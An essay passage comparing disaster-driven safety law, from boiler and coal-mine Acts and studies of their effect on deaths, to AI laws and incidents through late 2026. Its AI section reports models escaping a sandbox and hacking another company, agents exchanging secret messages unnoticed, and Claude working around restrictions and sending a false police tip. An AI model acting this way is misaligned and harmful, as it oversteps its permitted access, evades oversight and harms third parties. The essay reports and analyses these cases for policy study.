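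A second shoe factory explosion followed at Lynn in 1906, and the governor of Massachusetts demanded action in his inaugural address. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Ohio passed its own law in 1911. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) cites Brockton as a case of disaster leading to regulation, which seems right for Massachusetts. American boiler regulation began earlier, however. Philadelphia had required inspections under a state law of 1864, and from 1869 owners could use Hartford's certificates to comply with it.

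Boiler-makers now faced a different set of rules in each state. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen one boiler with twenty-two stamps on it. In 1911 Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), proposed a common code. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote it. The 114-page first edition came out in 1915. By the early 2000s, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of the code by law.

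Private inspectors and engineers therefore both delayed safety law and helped to write it. The delay is clearest in Britain, where the inspection bodies campaigned against compulsory inspection for decades, although reluctant officials and indifferent unions might have held it back anyway. In the United States, private engineers supplied much of the rules' content. The Hartford company, now called HSB, claims its standards quickly became the specifications for American boilers. The ASME code drew on makers and users as well as officials. But a public board in Massachusetts had written binding rules first, after an explosion that private inspection had failed to prevent. Once states adopted the ASME code, it also applied to owners who had never bought boiler insurance.

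## Studies across many disasters: how often law followed and whether deaths fell

Histories of boiler regulation cover the Brockton explosion because rules followed it, and leave out the many explosions that changed no law. Accounts of mining have the same bias. *Underground Coal Mining Disasters and Fatalities*, a review by the CDC, the American public health agency, says "many" of the 513 disasters between 1900 and 2006 led to new laws, but it links only a handful to a particular Act.

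All six major federal coal mine Acts (1910, 1941, 1952, 1969, 1977 and 2006) came within two years after a disaster. But far from every disaster led to an Act, so the support for the disaster explanation is weaker than the first count alone suggests.

### How often an Act followed

MSHA counts coal disasters in blocks of twenty-five years:

305 (1901–25) + 147 (1926–50) + 35 (1951–75) + 18 (since 1976) = 505

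The latest of these was Upper Big Branch in 2010. If each Act had a single trigger, six of the 505 disasters (1.2 per cent) triggered one. A more generous method counts every disaster in the two years before an Act. The dates are exact for the last two Acts, but the figures below for the earlier ones are estimates based on the number of disasters per year.

- 1910 Act: about 35, including all 20 disasters of 1909
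- 1941 Act: about 12
- 1952 Act: about 5
- 1969 Act: about 3
- 1977 Act: 2 (Scotia and a flood at Tower City, Pennsylvania)
- 2006 Act: 2 (Sago and Darby)

About 59 of the 505 disasters, or 12 per cent, came in the two years before an Act of Congress. If Congress had passed the Acts at random dates, the share would have been about the same, because the six two-year periods cover 12 of the 110 years from 1901 to 2010, or 11 per cent.

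The largest disasters were different. Since 1940, six coal disasters have killed more than 70 people:

| Disaster | Deaths | Time until the next major Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bartley, West Virginia, January 1940 | 91 | 16 months |
| Willow Grove, Ohio, March 1940 | 72 | 14 months |
| Smith mine, Montana, March 1943 | 74 | Over 9 years |
| Centralia, Illinois, March 1947 | 111 | Over 5 years |
| West Frankfort, Illinois, December 1951 | 119 | 7 months |
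| Farmington, West Virginia, November 1968 | 78 | 13 months |

An Act followed four of the six very large disasters (67 per cent) within two years, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance. The gap is wide enough to suggest that such disasters sped up legislation, although there were only six cases and two of the four were followed by the same Act.

The share of disasters followed by a major Act depends heavily on the cut-offs. With a one-year limit, it falls to one in six, West Frankfort, while a ten-year limit includes all six. Counting the temporary safety standards of 1947 would add Centralia and raise the share within two years to five of six. Only Centralia and West Frankfort killed at least 100 people, and a major Act followed one of them within two years. Monongah, the worst disaster of all, misses the two-year limit by five months.

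Starting before 1940 also lowers the share of disasters followed by a law. For the states alphabetically from Alabama to Kentucky, the Denver Public Library's *United States Mining Disasters Index* lists eight coal disasters with more than 70 dead between 1900 and 1939, not counting three entries whose death counts look like misprints. Three of the eight happened in the two years before the 1910 Act, but one of those, at Palos in Alabama, came less than two weeks before it, too late to have prompted it.

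The number of deaths alone can't explain which disasters led to new laws. Three explosions in Kentucky and Tennessee killed 28 miners between 7 December 1981 and 20 January 1982, but Congress passed no new Act. CDC credits the 2006 Act to three accidents that killed 19 miners in five months. An explosion at Brookwood, Alabama, killed 13 miners, one more than died at Sago, and no Act followed for almost five years. The explosion came twelve days after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress and the press had little attention for other matters.

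### Theories of when a disaster matters

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed 247 people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that run largely independently: people notice problems, specialists work on proposals (often for years), and politics changes with elections, the public mood and organised pressure. A law becomes likely when someone connects a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment during a short "policy window".

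A disaster can open such a window by making a problem hard to ignore. Kingdon thought this was seldom enough by itself, and that disasters had the most effect when they confirmed a worry people already had. Armagh fits his account well, since Hicks Beach had a tested brake and years of draft bills to draw on. But historians often recognise a window only because a law went through it, so if a disaster leads to no law, one can always say that the window never opened.

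Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the idea easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997) by defining in advance which events should count. A potential focusing event had to be sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. He then compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better policy. Few advocates did the same after hurricanes, though hurricanes were a familiar and costly danger. On this view, an event's effect depends a good deal on who is ready to use it to press for change.

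Birkland's definition explains why mining laws concentrated on explosions. Roof falls usually killed one or two men at a time and lacked most of the features on his list. CDC's *Mine Disasters by Accident Type, 1839-2023 (N=726)* attributes 538 of the 726 disasters in all kinds of mines to explosions and only 37 to falls of ground. The explosions of 1981 and 1982 also met every part of the definition, but the government did not act. Curran attributes this inaction to the government's hostility to unions and regulation, which fits Kingdon's view that a disaster also needs the right political conditions to prompt action.

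The historian Oliver MacDonagh put much less weight on single events. He studied the British laws on emigrant ships, which began in 1803, and in 1958 proposed a general sequence. Someone exposes an intolerable evil, and Parliament responds with a law too weak to stop it. When people notice the failure, the government appoints officers to enforce the law. The officers learn how shipowners evade it and ask for wider powers. Eventually they and their superiors treat regulation as permanent work that needs constant adjustment. After the first exposure, most of the pressure for stronger law comes from inside the government.

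American coal law followed roughly this order, from the research bureau of 1910 to the fines of 1969. But MacDonagh's model doesn't explain why these steps took fifty-nine years, and it fits other cases badly. British factory inspectors got a fencing law in 1844, but Parliament narrowed it in 1856, after the inspectors began to enforce it fully.

Jenifer Hart attacked the model in a 1965 article subtitled "A Tory Interpretation of History". She objected that MacDonagh and several other historians made reform seem almost automatic, as if evils disappeared once they became bad enough. She argued that people had to decide an evil was intolerable and persuade or defeat those who disagreed. She also thought these historians had played down the role of ideas, especially those of Jeremy Bentham and his followers, who judged laws by their effect on human happiness.

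Henry Parris, who studied the government's railway department, had made a related criticism in 1960. He agreed that officials, once appointed, did much to shape later laws and their own powers. But he thought MacDonagh had generalised too far from emigrant ships and underrated Bentham's influence on the decision to appoint such officials. The Factory Act of 1833 supports Parris on Bentham's influence, because Edwin Chadwick, Bentham's former secretary, was one of the main writers of the report that recommended inspectors.

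These theories mostly explain different things, since MacDonagh's focus on officials helps explain what the next law contained and Birkland's focus on events helps explain when it passed. The American Acts of 1941, 1952 and 1969 each gave federal inspectors new powers and passed within sixteen months of a disaster that killed more than 70 people. Hart's objection still applies to both theories, because somebody had to draft each bill and fight for it.

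### Before and after the coal Acts

The simplest test of whether these laws saved lives is to compare death rates before and after each Act. Each rate below is the total deaths over ten calendar years in MSHA's yearly table, divided by the number of miners, excluding the year of the Act.

| Act | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year, ten years before | Ten years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2.25 | 2.18 | −3% |
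| 1952 | 2.18 | 1.60 | −27% |
| 1969 | 1.72 | 0.78 | −55% |

On these figures the 1941 Act did almost nothing and the 1952 Act did a fair amount. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion about both. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the death rate after a law with what the earlier trend would have predicted. In its simplest form the equation is:

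rate = a + bt + cL + ds

Here t is the number of years since the series began, and b is the trend before the law. L is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards, so c measures a sudden change in the rate. s is the number of years since the law, so d measures the change in trend. Lewis-Beck and Alford tested the three Acts together and found that those of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate, but found no such effect for the 1952 Act.

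The two methods disagree because the death rate had already fallen before 1952. It rose to 3.0 per thousand in 1943, during the war, and then fell to 1.2 in 1949. In every year from 1953 to 1967 it was higher than in 1949. A ten-year average for 1942–51 includes the high wartime rates, so the period after 1952 looks like an improvement.

Lewis-Beck and Alford attribute the fall in the late 1940s to the 1941 Act, but that Act set no safety standards, and the rate rose for two years after it passed. Henderson mentions another possible cause, a safety code that the federal government enforced while it ran the unionised mines in 1946 and 1947. The union kept the code in its contracts after the owners took back control. Much of the fall came after that code, so their finding about the 1941 Act is less secure than the word "significantly" suggests.

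The 1969 result has better support. Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*, looked at underground and surface mines separately. This matters because surface mining is safer, so its growth could lower the overall death rate even if neither kind of mine improved. In the eleven years before the 1969 Act, the death rate had barely changed underground and had been rising at the surface. Both rates fell afterwards. Surface mines had been outside the 1952 federal law, and MSHA notes that the 1969 Act covered them. Because their death rate had been rising until then, its fall is harder to attribute to a long-term trend.

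Weeks and Fox also found that both rates rose from 1979 into the first half of 1982, and took this as evidence against the relaxation of safety policy then under way. In MSHA's table, deaths per thousand miners rose from 0.41 in 1978 to 0.61 in 1981, but fell to 0.35 by 1983, while Reagan was still president. Three or four years are too few to separate the effect of weaker enforcement from chance.

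### Henderson's case against the Acts

Henderson's dissertation is the most sceptical of the detailed studies. He argued on general grounds that the case for government intervention in mine safety was weak, then tested whether the Acts had worked. The 1952 Act exempted mines with fewer than fifteen men underground, so he expected operators to avoid it by moving production to small mines. He also expected injuries to fall in the regulated mines if the Act was effective.

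The small mines made up 63 per cent of underground coal mines before the Act and 82 per cent afterwards, and their share of soft-coal output rose from 4.6 to 8.5 per cent. Henderson concluded that the Act had caused the shift. But if operators had been dodging the rules, many should have cut their workforce to just below fifteen. He found instead that the share of mines with ten to fourteen men fell slightly, and that the main growth was in mines with one to four. Something other than the Act may have favoured very small mines in those years.

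To measure safety, he compared mines with at least twenty-five men underground, which the Act covered, with mines that had fewer than ten, which were exempt. The death rate per hour worked in the larger mines was 36 per cent of the rate in the small ones before the Act and 47 per cent afterwards, a change that could be due to chance. The exempt mines were more than twice as deadly in both periods, so if the Act pushed some production into them, it may have caused more deaths there.

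He also compared deaths from explosions and electricity, the main dangers the Act addressed, with all other deaths. For every 100 other deaths, there were 18.6 of these before the Act and 16.1 after it. Henderson concluded that the Act had not reduced injuries and put its direct benefits at zero. His test could not support so firm a conclusion, because deaths from the regulated dangers would have had to fall by more than half, compared with other deaths, to count as a significant change. The Act could have prevented a third of these deaths without producing a significant result.

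Still, an earlier regression study by W. H. Andrews and Carroll Christenson also found no effect, as did Lewis-Beck and Alford. Three different methods have therefore failed to detect an effect of the 1952 Act on overall safety. This is unsurprising, because the law exempted most mines and most kinds of accident.

The studies disagree about whether the 1969 Act reduced deaths. Henderson found that the 1966 extension to small mines reduced injuries somewhat, but that the 1969 Act had no effect on deaths. He predicted death rates for 1970 to 1973 from earlier years and compared them with the actual ones. Early in that period, on 30 December 1970, exactly a year after Nixon signed the Act, an explosion at Hyden, Kentucky, killed 38 miners. The death rate for 1970 was 1.8 per thousand, about the same as in the early 1960s. It fell to 0.9 by 1973, the last year Henderson covered, and to 0.6 by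 1977. Weeks and Fox followed the decline for much longer, which is a good reason to prefer their result.

Weeks (1991) judged that the 1969 and 1977 laws together had reduced both deaths and miners' exposure to coal dust. He found that productivity suffered at first but that the effect evened out later. The 1977 Act is much harder to judge alone. MSHA points to a sharp drop in mining deaths under it. Ruffennach (2002), in *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, found no reliable evidence that the Act made mines safer and thought it had probably slowed the improvement. Coal deaths per thousand miners did fall more slowly after 1977 than in the seven years before, but this would also be expected if the 1969 Act had already dealt with the easier problems, so the trend is weak evidence for either side.

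### Mines near a disaster

A disaster may make mines safer even if Congress does nothing. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, using quarterly records of American mines from 2000 to 2014. They studied other mines in the same state during the two years after a disaster, comparing each mine with itself over time and adjusting for changes that affected all mines at once. They also checked whether accidents or productivity had begun to change before the disaster, which would suggest another cause.

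In the second year after a disaster, the rate of less serious accidents in neighbouring mines was 18 per cent lower than average and the death rate was 80 per cent lower. Output per hour worked fell by 11 per cent. State figures also suggested that mining companies employed more managers. Federal inspectors did not pay these mines more attention, so extra inspections can't explain the change. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that owners became more afraid of the consequences of another accident, because the public and the authorities would be more likely to call it negligence.

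The 80 per cent figure is uncertain. MSHA lists only five coal disasters in those years, in four states, and deaths had become so rare that a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. The 18 per cent fall in lesser accidents is based on many more events.

The researchers also estimated that the extra safety was worth $1.93 for every hour worked, using a standard economic value of $6.5 million for each life saved. Replacing the lost output would have cost $4.84, about two and a half times as much. These figures are for caution driven by fear in mines that were already heavily regulated, so they are weak evidence about whether two exits or a working brake were worth the cost.

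A single death had a smaller effect than a disaster. After a miner died, inspectors visited that mine more often and lesser accidents fell by 14 per cent, but the researchers found no significant change in severe accidents or productivity. They also found no measurable drop in severe accidents after the 2006 Act.

These findings complicate the before-and-after studies, because Congress usually passed mining laws soon after disasters. If disasters make owners more careful anyway, some of the improvement after a law would have happened without it. Disasters also push up the death rate just before a law, which makes the later improvement look larger. The rate was 2.3 per thousand in 1968, the year of Farmington, compared with 1.6 in each of the two years before, so it would probably have fallen somewhat in 1969 whatever Congress did.

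Studying random inspections avoids both problems. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite a 2012 study by David Levine and others, which found that workplaces randomly picked for a safety inspection later had fewer injuries than similar ones, with no loss of sales or jobs. Because the inspections were random, a recent accident or a careful owner could not explain the difference. They also cite research by Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth, who found very small effects from mine safety enforcement. Levine's study has the better design, but it measures the effect of one more inspection in a country that already has safety laws, and no one has assigned a whole safety law at random.

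### Did workers' compensation make work safer?

Compensation laws made accidents more expensive for employers, who should prevent more of them when prevention is cheaper than paying compensation. But workers also lose less if they are injured, so they might take slightly more risk.

The economist James Chelius found in the 1970s that deaths from machinery fell in states that replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation. But in a 1987 study of coal-mining states in the early twentieth century, Fishback found that fatal accident rates rose after states adopted compensation. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the rise, because mine inspectors were already counting deaths.

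Fishback explains this by how miners worked. Each man or pair had a separate "room" underground and removed the coal that held up the roof. Miners were paid by the ton, so time spent setting props cost them money, and a foreman could not watch dozens of scattered rooms. Closer supervision was possible but expensive, and many employers apparently found it cheaper to pay for the accidents. If Fishback is right, the effect came from many small decisions to load one more car before propping the roof. In a factory, by contrast, the employer owned the machines and needed to install a guard on each only once.

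In steel, for example, the historian Mark Aldrich found that injuries fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. Companies set up safety departments, redesigned machines and trained new workers. Compensation laws gave them a reason to do so, but some large firms, including US Steel, had begun before those laws passed. Workers also changed jobs less often by the end, and new workers had far more accidents than experienced ones. Electric motors were also replacing the overhead shafts and belts that British mill owners had once refused to fence.

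### The long decline

American coal mining had 3.3 deaths per thousand miners in 1900 and 0.13 in 2025, according to MSHA's figures. Because the decline lasted so long, death rates will be higher before a law than after it for almost any year the law could have passed. Machines took over much of the most dangerous work, miners increasingly used steel bolts to hold layers of roof together from the late 1940s, and production moved to the surface. A statistical model can allow for these changes only if someone measured them, and many happened at about the same time as the laws. Safety rules could also speed up the adoption of a new machine, in which case both the law and the machine contributed to any fall in deaths.

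Total deaths are even more misleading than death rates because they also depend on the number of workers. *Correlational analysis of occupational accidents and the safety policies*, a study mainly of Chinese mines, divides the American record into a period of many deaths up to 1930, a rapid decline until 1970 and a stable period until 2012, and relates these stages to safety laws. But the number of American miners fell by 78 per cent between 1930 and 1970, which accounts for most of the decline in deaths. Mining became safer fastest during the supposedly stable period, with deaths per thousand miners falling by nearly 90 per cent between 1971 and 2012.

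Laws that aren't about safety can also affect accident rates. According to the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, yearly accidents on the major American freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, while traffic doubled. It attributes much of the drop to a 1980 law that let railroads set most of their own prices and drop unprofitable lines, which gave them more reason to maintain their track. It says safety rules also helped, but mostly before 1980.

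## AI incidents and AI laws so far

AI law is too new for the before-and-after studies that economists have run on coal mining. Most of the statutes date from 2024 or later, and some of their main duties have not yet taken effect. But researchers can already ask what came before each rule, who pressed for it and how long it took. As of December 2026, legislators had passed the broadest AI laws before any AI accident had killed people on a large scale, while the narrower rules mostly followed a particular harm or near miss.

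### Laws written ahead of the harm

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as helping to decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages.

No accident prompted the Commission's proposal, but the harms it addressed were not all hypothetical. In January 2021 the Dutch government had resigned over tax officials' false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of families, made partly with the help of risk-scoring software. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added those later, when millions of people were already using such models.

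The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. One aim was to give companies the technical standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

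That is a reasonable argument, because a duty to make a system accurate is hard to follow until someone has decided how to measure accuracy. Even with an agreed standard coupler, American railways needed two extra years to comply. Congress also extended the deadline for positive train control soon after a fatal derailment, so the lack of victims does not necessarily explain the European delay.

The same regulation added two bans. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, from 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. People were already using AI to make such images, so with these bans the EU was responding to harm.

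American states came closer to legislating purely in anticipation of harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and to be able to shut the models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A milder bill, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

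SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people. It also requires them to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed it. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had little to lose, like the mill owners whose mills already ran shorter hours.

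New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed a complete rewrite. City & State New York (2025) attributes the rewrite to pressure from AI developers, and adds that legislative leaders strengthened her version before she signed the bill that December. Eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the final text, which is largely aligned with California's law, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

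Both state laws address catastrophes that had not happened when the laws were passed. They require much less than the two-shaft law that Parliament passed after the Hartley accident. Like the British boiler law of 1882, they mostly require companies to report and explain, and they let the companies choose their safeguards.

Incident reports may also have less effect in California than they did in Victorian Britain. Henry Morley could attack the mill owners in 1855 because factory inspectors published casualty figures. The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may have trade secrets removed first. The state will publish summary reports starting in 2027.

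The definition of an incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, losing control of an AI model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Developers must also report some other events, including the theft of a model and deceptive behaviour that increases catastrophic risk. But if a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, much as one did in July 2026, it would not meet the loss-of-control definition unless someone was injured or killed.

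### Two deaths and a chatbot law

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot, a program that simulates a friend or partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. On 30 January 2025, California state senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker proposed SB 243 to regulate such chatbots. Garcia campaigned for the bill and testified at several hearings.

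Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Senator Steve Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, nineteen months after Setzer's death and six months after Raine's.

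Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine, protect minors from sexual content and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue, a right that American workers gave up under the compensation laws.

Setzer's death may well have prompted the bill, and Raine's helped it pass. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that many people opposed the bill at first, but that it gained a lot of support after Raine's death became known. It is less clear that the law would have failed without his death, because Utah, New York and Maine were also considering or passing chatbot laws in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It is similarly hard to say whether Illinois would have passed its compensation law without the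 Cherry mine fire.

These two boys died separately, as most miners and brakemen did, but a legislature acted on their deaths much faster than Parliament acted on coupling accidents. They were children, their parents could name the company they held responsible, and the lawsuits made private conversations public. The remedy also cost little compared with refitting every wagon in Britain.

Nobody knows how many suicides chatbots have contributed to. A suicide usually has several causes, and the companies hold most of the records. The annual reports may help, although reported cases could rise simply because someone has started counting, as happened in British mining.

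### Waymo and the freeways

California acted even faster in November 2026, when its DMV took Waymo's driverless taxis off the state's freeways without the state passing a law. On 18 May, some of the taxis had driven into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in four cities, updated its software and resumed in late July, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Then three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In early November, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

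On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. The order came less than six months after the May incidents and within two weeks of the one involving the highway patrol.

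The DMV could move quickly because it can restrict the permits Waymo needs to operate. The Victorian Board of Trade had a similar power over railways, but only until a line opened. The DMV also put the burden of proof on Waymo, which must provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before freeway service resumes.

This is the clearest case so far of officials acting on near misses. They were not acting purely in anticipation, though, because the cars had repeated a mistake that the company thought it had fixed. Officials can also use a power like this only where there is a permit to suspend. Developers of general-purpose AI models needed no comparable permit in the United States, which limited what officials could do when one of those models caused trouble.

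### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models for developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two models had escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them during a test. A model reportedly got out through a previously unknown security flaw, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). No one was reported hurt, and many people would call the incident a warning shot.

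Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and carry fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Its shutdown requirement closely resembles the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed nearly two years before the incident.

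The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released that draft on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, had also introduced a bill on incident reporting in late June.

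So the incident helped draw attention to proposals that mostly existed already, as the Colne Bridge fire did for Peel's factory bill. The FRONTIER Act's text supports this reading. A bill written in response to the July escape would presumably have dealt with containment from the start, but in August the congressman Suhas Subramanyam was still trying to add rules on containing AI models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

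Advocacy groups asked for an investigation and binding standards, and Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought there was little chance of an AI safety law before the November elections. The railway bill that followed the East Palestine derailment had stalled in much the same way.

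State laws are part of the disagreement. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also replace differing state standards with a national one. A federal law passed after the incident could therefore weaken protections that states had already adopted.

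Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites recent cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also says that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet and exchanged secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

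Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes in its definition of superintelligence any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Critics object that this would cover systems already on sale. Supporters might accept that, since they think companies are already losing control of their models, but such a broad definition makes the bill far harder to pass than a rule about audits. The bill had not become law by early December.

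### Incidents without a statute

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and this company policy was the only new rule to follow directly.

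AI-assisted cyberattacks did more damage that autumn, spread over many victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, though not all of them involved AI. The British agency said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, legislators might do more by requiring companies to protect their systems than by writing rules for AI developers. Attackers were also using cheap models that anyone can download, and a rule for the few largest developers might not cover those models.

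Governments mostly responded with diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary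 committee had requested in September.

### Insurers and unions

Some insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other firms sell new cover. Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers insurance against AI products that perform worse than promised. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This is close to what the Hartford company did for boilers, and it has the same weakness, because the developers most in need of inspection may never buy a policy. American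 compensation law came about partly because employers wanted to escape rising premiums, but none of the AI laws described here came mainly from employers or developers with that aim.

Unions have focused more on jobs, pay and surveillance than on catastrophic accidents. Hollywood writers won contract limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023. In 2025 California's unions backed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Newsom vetoed it the same month he signed the chatbot law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists unions among the critics of the June 2026 federal draft and describes its three-year freeze on state laws as the source of the revolt. Miners' and railwaymen's unions sought protection from machines that killed their own members. The people most exposed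 to an AI catastrophe share no particular employer or trade, so it is less obvious which union would campaign for them.

### The cases side by side

The table shows each lag from the starting point named in its last column.

| Law or incident | Harm beforehand | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No single incident | In force August 2024; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 3 years 3 months from the proposal |
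| California SB 53 | No catastrophe | Signed September 2025, after the veto of SB 1047 | Under 9 months from the bill's introduction |
| New York RAISE Act | No catastrophe | Signed December 2025; final version March 2026 | 9 months from first passage to the final version |
| Teenage suicides linked to chatbots | Two deaths cited for the law | California SB 243, October 2025 | 19 months from Setzer's death; 6 from Raine's |
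| Waymo cars in construction zones | No reported injuries | DMV order, November 2026 | Under 6 months from the May incidents |
| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face | Another company's systems compromised | Two House bills; no AI bill on the House floor by mid-September | 2 days from disclosure to the first bills |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Company suspended internet access in internal evaluations | No statute by early December 2026 |
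| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Many breaches | Official warnings and advice | No statute by early December 2026 |

A few years of cases cannot establish a pattern, and these cases are not a random sample. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents became public partly because the companies disclosed them, and nobody knows how many others stayed private. The list also leaves out most of the AI bills that failed without an incident to draw attention to them.

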